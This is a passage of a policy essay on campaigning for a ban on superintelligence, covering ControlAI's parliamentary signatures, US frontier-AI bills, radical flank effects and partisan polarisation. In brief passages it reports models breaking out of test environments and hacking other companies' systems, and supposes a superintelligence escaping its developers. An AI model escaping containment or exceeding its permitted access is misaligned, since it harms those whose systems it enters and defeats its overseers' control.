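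Crawford and Sobel's model supports this reply, within limits. Suppose Ellis has studied the danger and knows how serious it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Moore has not studied it and starts out thinking every level equally likely, but wants to be exactly as worried as the facts justify. If Ellis wants that too, Moore can believe whatever Ellis says. If Ellis wants Moore to be 10 points more worried than the facts justify, and Moore knows this, Moore will discount any precise figure. Ellis can then credibly tell Moore only whether the danger is above or below 30. If Ellis wants Moore to be more than 25 points too worried, Moore can learn nothing from what Ellis says.

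Two backbenchers from the same party, neither of whom gains from alarm, are probably close to the first case. A trusted friend's signature can therefore inform Moore even though the friend gave up nothing by signing. A signature from an opposition MP who would enjoy embarrassing the government is closer to the last case. The British text gives opposition MPs that motive because it refers to a broken promise. A Labour MP's signature should therefore influence Labour colleagues more than an opposition MP's.

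The reply also requires the statement's text to give Moore new information. Moore can already look up what Nobel Prize winners think, but not what Ellis thinks, and the British statement reveals only that Ellis regards superintelligence as a threat to security. If Moore takes the signature to mean that Ellis fears extinction, Moore may be wrong. A hundred such misreadings might help the campaign for a while, but a journalist could expose them by calling every signer and asking, "Do you think AI could kill everyone?" A campaign should ask its signers this question first.

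A signed statement supports an MP only in saying what its signers have said. An MP who calls for binding regulation can point to 125 colleagues who have done the same, but one who predicts human extinction in the Commons can point to far fewer, because most of the 125 have left that prediction to the experts. If ridicule keeps MPs from talking about extinction, they need to see colleagues using the word in their own sentences. The simplest fix would be to add a sentence in the signers' own voice, such as "We believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction." It would commit nobody to a vote, so it would be easier to sign than a call for a ban, and it would show colleagues that the signers themselves believe the risk is real, which the current text does not.

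There is some evidence that large numbers of low-effort signatures can accompany a serious law. Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a climate act in 2005, and lgonza and a co-author report that 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons, signed a motion in support. They describe signing such a motion as "essentially adding your name to a list". The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008. However, about 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations had joined the coalition. With that much outside pressure, ministers might have acted even if MPs had not signed. The case suggests that a campaign whose signatures commit MPs to little needs another source of pressure, such as the roughly 10,000 e-mails that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent.

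A researcher could test whether the signatures inform anyone by showing some MPs' staff the statement with its list of names, then asking how many of the signers think AI could cause extinction and how many would vote for a ban. The researcher would also ask the signers, in confidence, whether they hold these views. If the staff's guesses are close to the signers' answers, the list works as campaigners say it does. If the guesses are much too high, the list is misleading the staff, and if the staff say they have no idea, it isn't informing them.

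### Asking signers to do more

The information argument applies only to the early part of the strategy. A ban needs votes, and a campaign that wants to know how many it has must eventually ask lawmakers for something harder to give than a signature.

A speech is the natural next step after signing. Lawmakers have to make the claim in their own words instead of leaving it to experts, and opponents can quote the speech back at them for years. Far fewer lawmakers will give one. ControlAI's record of public declarations suggests that at most about one in six British signers had made the claim in a speech, article or interview.

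A written question to a minister is much easier. A staffer or campaigner can draft it in ten minutes, and it reveals little about how the person asking would vote. It is useful because the minister has to answer on the record. A campaign that asked lawmakers for questions instead of signatures might lose very few of them, and it would end up with government positions to argue with.

Backing an amendment takes more commitment than signing the statement, because an amendment contains legal text. Eleven MPs signed the amendment on emergency shutdown powers, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement. Some of the drop may be because Sobel had little time to gather names. The amendment would not have banned superintelligence, though it would have required the government to report on it as a possible cause of emergencies, so even these 11 have not all endorsed a ban.

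Supporting a bill is often less politically risky than it sounds. Pinsent Masons points out that bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Someone who signs a letter in favor of one can be fairly sure of never having to vote on it. If an MP thinks that voting either way would do them serious political harm, but that there is only a 2 percent chance of a real vote, the expected harm from signing is a fiftieth of the harm from voting. The September letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement is, but it falls well short of a promised vote.

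A promise to vote for a ban would be the most informative statement, and would shrink the list the most. It would also remove the wrong people, because ministers, government whips and the MPs who assist ministers have to vote with the government or give up their posts. They could not make the promise unless the government already supported a ban, and many ambitious backbenchers would hold back for the same reason. The list would consist mainly of opposition members and of government backbenchers who have stopped hoping for promotion. The promise is also hard to word. The students in 2010 could ask candidates to oppose any rise in fees, which everyone understood, but few sensible lawmakers will promise to support a ban they have not read. The text would need to state the minimum that a bill must contain, including a definition of superintelligence.

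A campaign could offer more than one level of commitment by keeping the mild statement and adding two optional boxes, "I believe superintelligence could cause human extinction" and "I would vote for a law against developing it". It would still have a long list to reassure lawmakers who don't want to sign alone, and it would learn which signers it can count on. But reporters would lead with the smaller number. A headline that only 30 of 125 supporters would vote for a ban could undo some of the benefit of having 125 signers, so a campaign might prefer to keep answers to the second box private until enough signers had ticked it.

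The most powerful people can get away with very vague statements. On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, his government had refused to back Sobel's bill. The companies building superintelligence could endorse the principle too, since they all say they intend to stay in control of it. But Burnham can introduce legislation and 70 backbenchers and peers cannot, so a more precise statement from him would be worth many of their signatures. Any MP on the list could ask him whether a company that cannot show how it would control a superintelligence should be free to build one in Britain.

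## Asking for one thing or for several

Burnham could endorse human control of AI while refusing to back Sobel's bill, because the principle does not commit Britain to any particular law. Campaigners can make this kind of answer harder to give by asking for one specific thing. A request to ban superintelligence is easy to remember, and anyone can check whether a government has granted it. If campaigners make ten requests, a minister can grant the easiest few and claim to have acted. But many people who worry about AI don't want a ban, or want other things first, and a campaign that asks only for a ban has little to offer them.

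### ControlAI's case for a narrow campaign

Gabriel Alfour recalls in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* that ControlAI started more broadly, with short campaigns on the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. It then raised money to concentrate on superintelligence and extinction risk, but narrowing the subject was not enough by itself. Staff began with traditional methods and found it hard to tell how much they had contributed to any outcome. Things improved only when they turned to informing lawmakers directly, which gave them briefings and signatures to count. Having results to count makes a campaign easier to manage, but a group that quietly got one good clause into the AI Act might have achieved more than a group with 125 signatures, even if it could not prove it.

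Alfour's main complaint is about other organizations. Before the campaign began, many policy experts warned that politicians could not be told about extinction, and some recommended working on "current issues" instead. Alfour sees this advice as part of the long silence about extinction risk that *Designing the DIP* criticizes, and calls whatever keeps producing it "the Spectre". Alfour blames people's fear of seeming extreme and their ties to AI companies, and thinks politicians are hearing the argument ten years late as a result.

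The experts were wrong about whether lawmakers would listen. A commenter on Alfour's post doubted that this meant much, and looked up five of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement. The commenter could find remarks about superintelligence from only one of them, Ben Lake, and found that the others had either said nothing about AI or talked about deepfakes, sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok, or data centers. The commenter also found that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on the harms of chatbots, at a time when 35 had signed ControlAI's statement. This partly supports Alfour, since a statement mentioning extinction got about as many signatures as a motion about a much more familiar problem. However, ControlAI had spent more than a year on briefings to get its 35, and the motion may have taken far less work.

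A group can also be honest about its motives more easily when its campaign is narrow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour's post appeared, called ControlAI's deepfakes campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. Whoever is right, a group that mainly fears extinction but campaigns on something more popular will invite this suspicion, and a lawmaker who learns its real motive later may feel used.

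Honesty requires campaigners to give their real reason, but it doesn't require them to ask only for a ban. A campaigner can tell an MP, "I think this could kill everyone," and then ask for inspections. ControlAI's own plan includes a licensing system and a ban on automated AI research as well as a ban on superintelligence. Alfour's argument is much stronger as a case for giving lawmakers one reason than as a case for making one demand.

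A single demand can also be easier to dilute than it looks. Opponents can leave a ban in a bill but weaken it by changing the definition of superintelligence. A law against systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", one of ControlAI's definitions, would let a company build an AI that outperforms any thousand people. The government could then say it had banned superintelligence, and the campaign would struggle to explain its objection to the public.

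### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who study the harms of AI, replied that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from what companies are already doing. They listed worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. A ban on superintelligence would do little about the first three. It might prevent the most extreme concentration of power, in which one company or government controls a superintelligence, but it would not weaken the companies that dominate AI today.

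Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the problems it causes now or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

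This is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about biased or abusive AI. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time for hearings and bills. In Britain, for example, a ballot each session gives 20 MPs priority for debating their bills, and an MP who uses that priority for a bill on superintelligence cannot use it for one on deepfakes. The five MPs the commenter looked up don't seem to have been distracted, since those who talked about AI mostly still talked about present harms, but five is a tiny sample. Someone could test this by comparing how often signers and similar non-signers raised other AI issues in Parliament before and after the signers joined the list.

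If voters care more about immediate harms than about extinction, as the experiments suggest, a lawmaker who wants to please them has more reason to act on immediate harms. A campaign that mentions only extinction therefore relies on the weaker concern.

### The case for resilience

Some critics think campaigners have chosen the wrong goal as well as the wrong message. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, whichever AI system causes them. An e-mail filter that catches fraud, for example, works no matter which model wrote the message. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong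 hands.

They also criticize many AI executives for ignoring everything that slows a technology's effects on society, such as regulation and the habits of organizations. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and therefore treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species. They argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal in this sense.

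As with the extinction argument itself, much depends on whether the first serious failures are small enough to learn from. If they are, resilience measures are more useful than a ban. If a superintelligence can outwit everyone who tries to contain it, better e-mail filters and software patches won't protect anyone. A lawmaker who is unsure which is true can support both, because hardly any resilience measures make a ban harder to pass, except by taking up time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They could reasonably say that ControlAI's lawmakers will use their limited time on the ban first.

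### Lawmakers who want oversight

A ban-only campaign has a more immediate problem with politicians like Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports his argument that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Moran would probably refuse to support a ban, but he might cosponsor a bill requiring outside audits. Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, a proposal for federal safety requirements, wants companies to show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She is asking for better testing, and expects companies to go on releasing AI.

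Organizations also find it easier to agree on oversight than on a ban. In September 2026, a broad coalition wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed it, along with groups that focus on catastrophic risk. The coalition asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that states may exceed, but it did not ask for a ban.

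So groups with very different concerns were willing to mention existential risk when they could all accept the accompanying demand. This suggests that a coalition's demands limit who will join more than its reasons do, although nobody knows how many of these groups would have signed a letter asking for a ban. The Future of Life Institute also signed, even though it organized the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition. Evidently a group can ask for a ban in one statement and for less in another without its allies objecting.

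### What the three bills in Congress would do

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI (the most advanced models) were before members of Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the proposals share a basic design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

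| Proposal | Main requirements | How well extinction risk supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody may develop it | Strongly, if nobody knows how to make it safe |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards | Weakly, because an evaluation can find a danger that no standard forbids |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release, with independent evaluations | Partly, because a model could cause a disaster before its release |
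| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, liability and possible limits on growth in capabilities | Strongly for the limits on growth, weakly for liability |

The FRONTIER Act began as a milder bill. In July 2026, its sponsors proposed requirements that vary with the size of the developer, including published descriptions of models, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws alone, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it. A bill can therefore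 lose some of its supporters, at least for a while, even over a change well short of a ban.

Acknowledging extinction risk gives lawmakers a reason to support some parts of these bills but not others. For example, testing a model just before release is early enough if the worry is public misuse, but it may be too late if the worry is that a superintelligence will escape its developers, who will already have been using it themselves. The MONITOR Act requires approval at release, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies deploy them even internally. A ban would apply earlier still, before a company trained the model.

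The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth come closest to a ban. Its draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers make sense if AI might become too capable for people to control, and a lawmaker would struggle to justify them by pointing to deepfakes or biased hiring software. However, an administration that wanted faster progress could leave them unused, whereas a ban would apply unless Congress repealed it.

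Liability is a much weaker protection against extinction. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This gives a company good reason to prevent a hack costing $50 million, but adds little reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) tries to solve this problem by proposing extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk they took as well as the harm they did. The proposal can work only if smaller accidents happen before one that causes extinction.

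Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Someone who accepted the extinction argument and expected superintelligence before then would have to rely on the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model, which would be available almost immediately.

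The sponsors give other reasons for acting. Sara Jacobs mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, and Don Beyer mentions recent incidents and experts' warnings. Neither used the word "extinction" when announcing the outline. Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, comes closer in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He recalls hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Bernie Sanders has heard much the same warnings and wants to outlaw superintelligence. Acknowledging the risk leads lawmakers to want something done, but they can still disagree widely about what to do, as Schiff and Sanders do.

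### Whether a demand for a ban hurts milder proposals

The pseudonymous blogger segyges argues in *Against Doom and Pause AI* that AI is risky in the same way as other sciences. If so, campaigning for a ban is likely to backfire, because the noise makes it harder to win support for measures such as safety evaluations and criteria for releasing models. The opposite theory, also popular, is that more extreme campaigners may help moderate reformers by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect.

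Congress has not behaved as segyges would predict. Sanders and Greg Casar proposed their ban in September 2026, and stronger bills on evaluations followed within three months. Hashim and colleagues say that politicians have moved from vague statements about doing something to substantive bill text. But a summer of AI incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic could have produced the same bills without the ban proposal.

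In *Radical flank effects of social movement factions*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more if they also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, although its description was the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda pursued by ordinary means did not.

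ControlAI has a radical agenda, but its tactics are ordinary ones such as polite e-mails and meetings. On this evidence, its demand for a ban should do little to make the MONITOR Act look moderate, though there is also little sign that it would make the act look worse. Protesters who block the doors of AI companies are more like the radical groups in the experiments, and they might help ControlAI by making its staff look moderate. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. After Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's main ring road, people who had become more aware of them also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

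All of this research is about the public's attitude to campaign groups. Lawmakers know much more than the public about the groups that lobby them, and they choose between bills rather than descriptions of activists. A closer test would show legislative staff the MONITOR Act, either alone or next to a bill banning superintelligence, and ask whether their member would support the Act.

### Choosing what to ask for

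Suppose that a campaign asking only for a ban has a 10 percent chance of getting one, and that a ban would remove 90 percent of the extinction risk. If the campaign also asks for interim measures, its chance of getting a ban falls to 7 percent because some lawmakers support those measures instead. But if the ban fails, the interim measures have a 40 percent chance of passing. On these figures, the broader campaign reduces risk more if the interim measures would remove more than about 7 percent of it. Inspectors who work inside AI companies and have the power to stop a dangerous model seem likely to remove at least that much.

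However, other groups are already working for interim measures. If these measures had a 30 percent chance of passing without the campaign's help, they would need to remove about 26 percent of the risk to justify the broader campaign. A group that asks only for a ban therefore makes more sense in Washington, where ARI and its allies are pushing for oversight anyway, than in a country where nobody else is. Such a group still takes a large gamble, because if the ban fails, its supporters have agreed to nothing else and it may have no say in the law that passes instead. A commenter on Alfour's post argued that it remains an open question whether demanding an immediate moratorium works better than getting more support for Britain's AI Security Institute and better evaluations.

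Adding interim measures gives the campaign something to win before a ban, and gives people like Moran a reason to keep talking to it. Asking for a ban first may also make lawmakers more likely to agree to the smaller measures. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked college students to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 17 percent agreed. When they first asked students to counsel young offenders every week for two years, everyone refused, but half then agreed to the trip. The effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. A campaigner who has just heard a lawmaker refuse a ban might therefore do better to ask for something smaller in the same meeting than to leave that to another organization. But lawmakers are more used to bargaining than students are, and once they learn that a smaller request always follows, they can refuse the first one without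 considering it.

The danger is that lawmakers pass the interim measures and stop there. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made this argument about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October 2026. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model, and warned that it could end the opportunity to pass stronger laws. The draft did not have that effect, since by December Hashim was welcoming the strongest bills yet. But a weak bill that became law might, because a government that has just spent a year passing it can tell campaigners to wait and see how it works.

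Campaigners can reduce this danger by choosing interim measures that a ban would also need. Someone would have to check that companies obeyed a ban, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would already be inside the companies and know what they were building. Limits on capability growth could become a ban if a regulator set them low enough. Campaigners should be warier of a bill that gives companies a legal right to release any model that passes certain tests, or that stops states from passing stricter laws, because a later ban would have to undo such a bill.

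The third possibility is to ask lawmakers to acknowledge the danger without asking for any policy. The 2023 statement on extinction risk did this, which is why people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Schiff and Sanders could sign the same sentence today, and so could Kapoor and his co-authors if they thought the risk was real but preferred to address it by building resilience. A campaign that asks only for acknowledgment doesn't have to defend a definition of superintelligence or explain what a ban would do to the economy.

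Lawmakers who have acknowledged a danger soon want to know what to do about it. If the campaign has no answer, they will ask someone else, and AI companies have draft bills ready. Acknowledgment alone is probably the best request in a country like Germany, where ControlAI lists a single supporter and there is no bill to debate. It is no longer enough in Washington, where a member of Congress who says AI could kill everyone can expect a reporter to ask which of the bills they support.

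## Keeping support across parties

A member of Congress who tells a reporter they support a ban on superintelligence is backing a bill by Bernie Sanders, the best-known progressive in Congress, and Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives' caucus. A Republican who privately fears superintelligence might refuse to join them simply because the other party has taken up the cause. ControlAI's strategy is vulnerable to this kind of partisan backlash because a public list of supporters also shows which party they belong to.

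### How a cause becomes one party's cause

Backlash would probably start with an imbalance among a campaign's first supporters, who may come mostly from one party simply because its members were easier to meet. Reporters quote those supporters, so voters hear about the danger mainly from that party's politicians. Voters who distrust the party begin to distrust the warning, and politicians who need their votes keep away, so an even larger share of the next supporters comes from the same party.

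In Granovetter's threshold model, every new speaker makes others more likely to speak, but backlash could make some less likely to. Suppose a Republican counts each Republican name as one supporter and each Democratic name as minus a quarter. A list of 8 Republicans and 12 Democrats then counts as 5 supporters. If 20 more Democrats sign, it counts as zero, and a Republican who would have spoken with five supporters stays silent. Nobody has measured the real weights, and a Democratic name may well have a small positive weight, but if the weight is negative, a campaign can lose support by adding names.

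Much Republican opposition has causes other than dislike of Democrats. Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would lock in the dominance of giant companies would apply equally to a Republican bill. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported that the Trump administration told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had failed to pass safeguards of his own. Republicans were on both sides of these disputes, so belief in deregulation and the interests of AI companies explain them better than partisanship does. Finding a Republican co-sponsor may therefore win over a senator who distrusts Democrats, but it will do little to persuade one who distrusts regulation.

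The demand can also divide the parties. Jacobson and colleagues, who studied the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, describe four things that can make an AI issue partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who argues for it, and which established policy area it becomes part of. AI bills passed with support from both parties while sponsors relied on academics and avoided old disputes such as policing. Agreement weakened as legislators moved on to stronger rules. Most of these factors favor agreement on extinction risk, since neither party is identified with the issue and scientists can make the case. But a ban is about as strong a rule as a legislature can pass, so a campaign could keep both parties' support while asking lawmakers to acknowledge the risk, then lose one party when it asks for a ban.

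### What happened with climate change

Republican voters have become much more skeptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, traced the change using nearly 200 opinion polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. Skepticism rose and fell with what party leaders said in the news, and the link was strongest for Democratic leaders. Republicans seem to have reacted more to hearing Democrats endorse the science than to hearing their own side question it. Something else could have moved both the coverage and the opinions, so Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment on party messages with 3,000 Americans, and the results supported their explanation.

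Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested whether support for a climate policy depends on which party proposes it. In 2014 they asked a national panel of 1,056 people about a plan to put a price on carbon emissions. Some people read that Democrats in the House had proposed the plan and Republicans opposed it, while others read the reverse. On a scale from −3 to 3, Republicans' average support was 0.67 for the Republican plan and −0.07 for the Democratic one. Democrats' average support was 1.45 for their own party's plan and 0.85 for the other's. The effect was about the same whether the plan was a cap-and-trade scheme, which people associate with Democrats, or a carbon tax offset by other tax cuts, which some conservatives had favored.

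Republicans ended up almost exactly neutral about the Democratic plan, so "backlash" overstates their reaction. Respondents guessed that the average Republican would rate it much lower, at −0.82. A politician who made the same mistake would take what was mostly indifference for hostility. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, told Van Boven and colleagues that nobody dared ask a question at a talk he gave to Republicans in Utah, because a "loudmouth" would attack anyone who seemed to believe in climate change. He said people told him privately that something had to be done.

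Inglis spent six years in Congress calling climate change "hooey". By his own account, all he knew about the issue was that Al Gore was for it, so he was against it. He later changed his mind, proposed a carbon tax and lost the 2010 Republican primary badly. Other Republicans will have noticed his defeat, but it does not show how much admitting to a belief in climate change hurts a candidate, because Inglis had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which many Republican voters hated.

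In every version of the carbon experiment, one party proposed the plan and the other opposed it. We can't tell from this how Republicans would have reacted to a Democratic plan that some Republicans supported, which is the situation a cross-party campaign is trying to create.

Britain's experience suggests that cross-party support for a law may not last. The Climate Change Act passed almost unanimously in 2008, under a Labour government. According to lgonza and a co-author, Conservative MPs began organizing open letters against net zero policies in 2021 and gathered about 50 names in three years. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act. Rising energy bills and competition from Reform UK, a party further to the right, may explain this just as well as dislike of Labour does. Still, the consensus lasted long enough to pass the law and keep it for 17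 years, which might be enough for a campaign that expects superintelligence within a few years.

### Putting a politician's name on an AI policy

The closest test for AI is in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) by the polling company Verasight, which asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that Bernie Sanders was behind the idea, and the others saw no name. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without the name and 48 percent with it. Among all respondents, support was 69 percent without the name and 64 percent with it.

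If Republicans made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that 11-point gap is roughly 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about 20 points. The result also may not generalize to a ban on superintelligence. Public ownership sounds like a Sanders proposal, so Republicans who saw no name may already have guessed it was his. A ban does not obviously belong to either party, so his name might reduce support for it more.

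Warnings about AI do not seem to divide people when they are not tied to a party. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and the economy, written as if by a politician, or read nothing. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic and pessimistic statements each had more effect on people who began with the opposite view, which brought optimists and pessimists closer together.

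The same experiment gives campaigners little reason to expect a popular movement. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did. The optimistic and balanced statements made people slightly less willing to sign one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have left the subject alone, since it gives them neither a clear dividing line nor many activists. The statements in the experiment were about jobs and wages, though, and people might respond differently to a warning about extinction.

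A better experiment would show people the text of a superintelligence ban with no sponsor, a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor, or one from each party. It would be cheap to run, and about 600 Republicans per version would be enough to reliably detect an 8-point effect. The version with two sponsors matters most, because it would show whether adding a Republican sponsor cancels the effect of a Democratic one. ControlAI could run the British equivalent with Labour and Conservative sponsors before its next launch.

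### The parties of the British signers

ControlAI describes its British supporters as cross-party but does not print their parties next to their names. Its list included 44 MPs in May 2026, slightly fewer than its published total implies. They divide by party as follows, with seats as of the 2024 general election.

| Party | MPs who signed | Share of MPs who signed | Share of Commons seats | Share of the party's MPs |
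|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 57% | 63% | 6% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 11% | 1% | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 9% | 1% | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 9% | 1% | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 7% | 19% | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Others | 2 | 5% | 4% | 8% |

Labour's share of the names is close to what one would expect. The imbalance comes from the Greens, Plaid Cymru and the Scottish National Party, all on the left or center-left, which together supply almost a third of the names. Several of the Labour signers, such as John McDonnell and Nadia Whittome, are also well to the left of their party. The only Conservatives on the list are Sir John Whittingdale, Sir Desmond Swayne and Bob Blackman, who was elected in 2024 to chair the committee of Conservative backbenchers.

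In the House of Lords, by contrast, 17 of the 44 peers on the list, or 39 percent, have sat as Conservatives, when the party had roughly a third of the House. They include Viscount Camrose and a former leader of the Lords, Baroness Evans. About nine more are crossbenchers, who belong to no party.

Conservative politicians can evidently accept the argument, at least as the mild British statement puts it. Conservative MPs may be holding back because they answer to voters and local party members, but ControlAI may also have briefed fewer of them. If half of the Conservative MPs it met signed, the list is short because it met only about six. The table is weak evidence of each party's views, since the Liberal Democrat row is nearly empty even though that party has no obvious reason to avoid a cause popular with Labour and the Greens.

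### Who has spoken in Congress

In the US, open acknowledgment of extinction risk has come mostly from Democrats and their allies. For example, Ted Lieu signed a statement on the risk in 2023, Bernie Sanders (an independent who sits with the Democrats) introduced a bill in September 2026, and Adam Schiff wrote an article later that year. Democrats also made most of the calls for urgent action after Jacob Coxon's warning.

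Republicans who take the dangers seriously have tended to describe them differently. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, joined colleagues from both parties in proposing federal oversight of extreme risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI for dangers that include losing control of it. Rick Crawford takes artificial general intelligence seriously but does not discuss extinction, and Celeste Maloy wants better testing.

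The split between the parties is partial. Republicans who want to talk about losing control of AI can cite Hawley, but few of their colleagues have used the word "extinction." If reporters keep quoting Sanders on extinction, the word may come to sound Democratic.

### Why agreement among voters may not last

American voters are much less divided than that. In a 2025 poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI will threaten humanity's future. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* gives some of the results by party. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* covers a poll on worries about work, and Tech Brew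 (2025) reports a Pew survey on trust.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity (UMass Amherst) | 60% | 53% |
| The AI industry needs guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
| Government should be able to block an AI system that poses a risk (Verasight) | 83% | 80% |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI, among workers (ScienceBlog) | 50% | 32% |
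| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew) | 36% | 54% |

The gap between the parties is 7 points on humanity's future and 18 on jobs. Campaigners who talk about jobs to broaden their support may therefore be choosing the more partisan subject, though this compares polls with different wording, and a personal worry with a belief about the world. The last row probably reflects who was president. Republicans would presumably trust the government less under a Democrat, so some of their support for regulation may depend on who would be regulating. According to Tech Brew, 54 percent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trust the European Union on AI, which is a problem for anyone proposing a treaty led by Europe.

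Few voters care enough about extinction risk from AI to resist their own party over it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only about 2 percent of the sample thought this and also put AI among their two most important issues, while the other 25 percent did not. Voters who don't treat AI as a priority could change their view to match their party's leaders without much discomfort.

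Voters in both parties can also keep agreeing without changing policy. In 2016, 63 percent of Republicans in a panel surveyed by Van Boven and colleagues still believed in climate change, but Congress did not pass a climate policy. Members of Congress listen most to donors and primary voters, whose views can be far from those of the average supporter.

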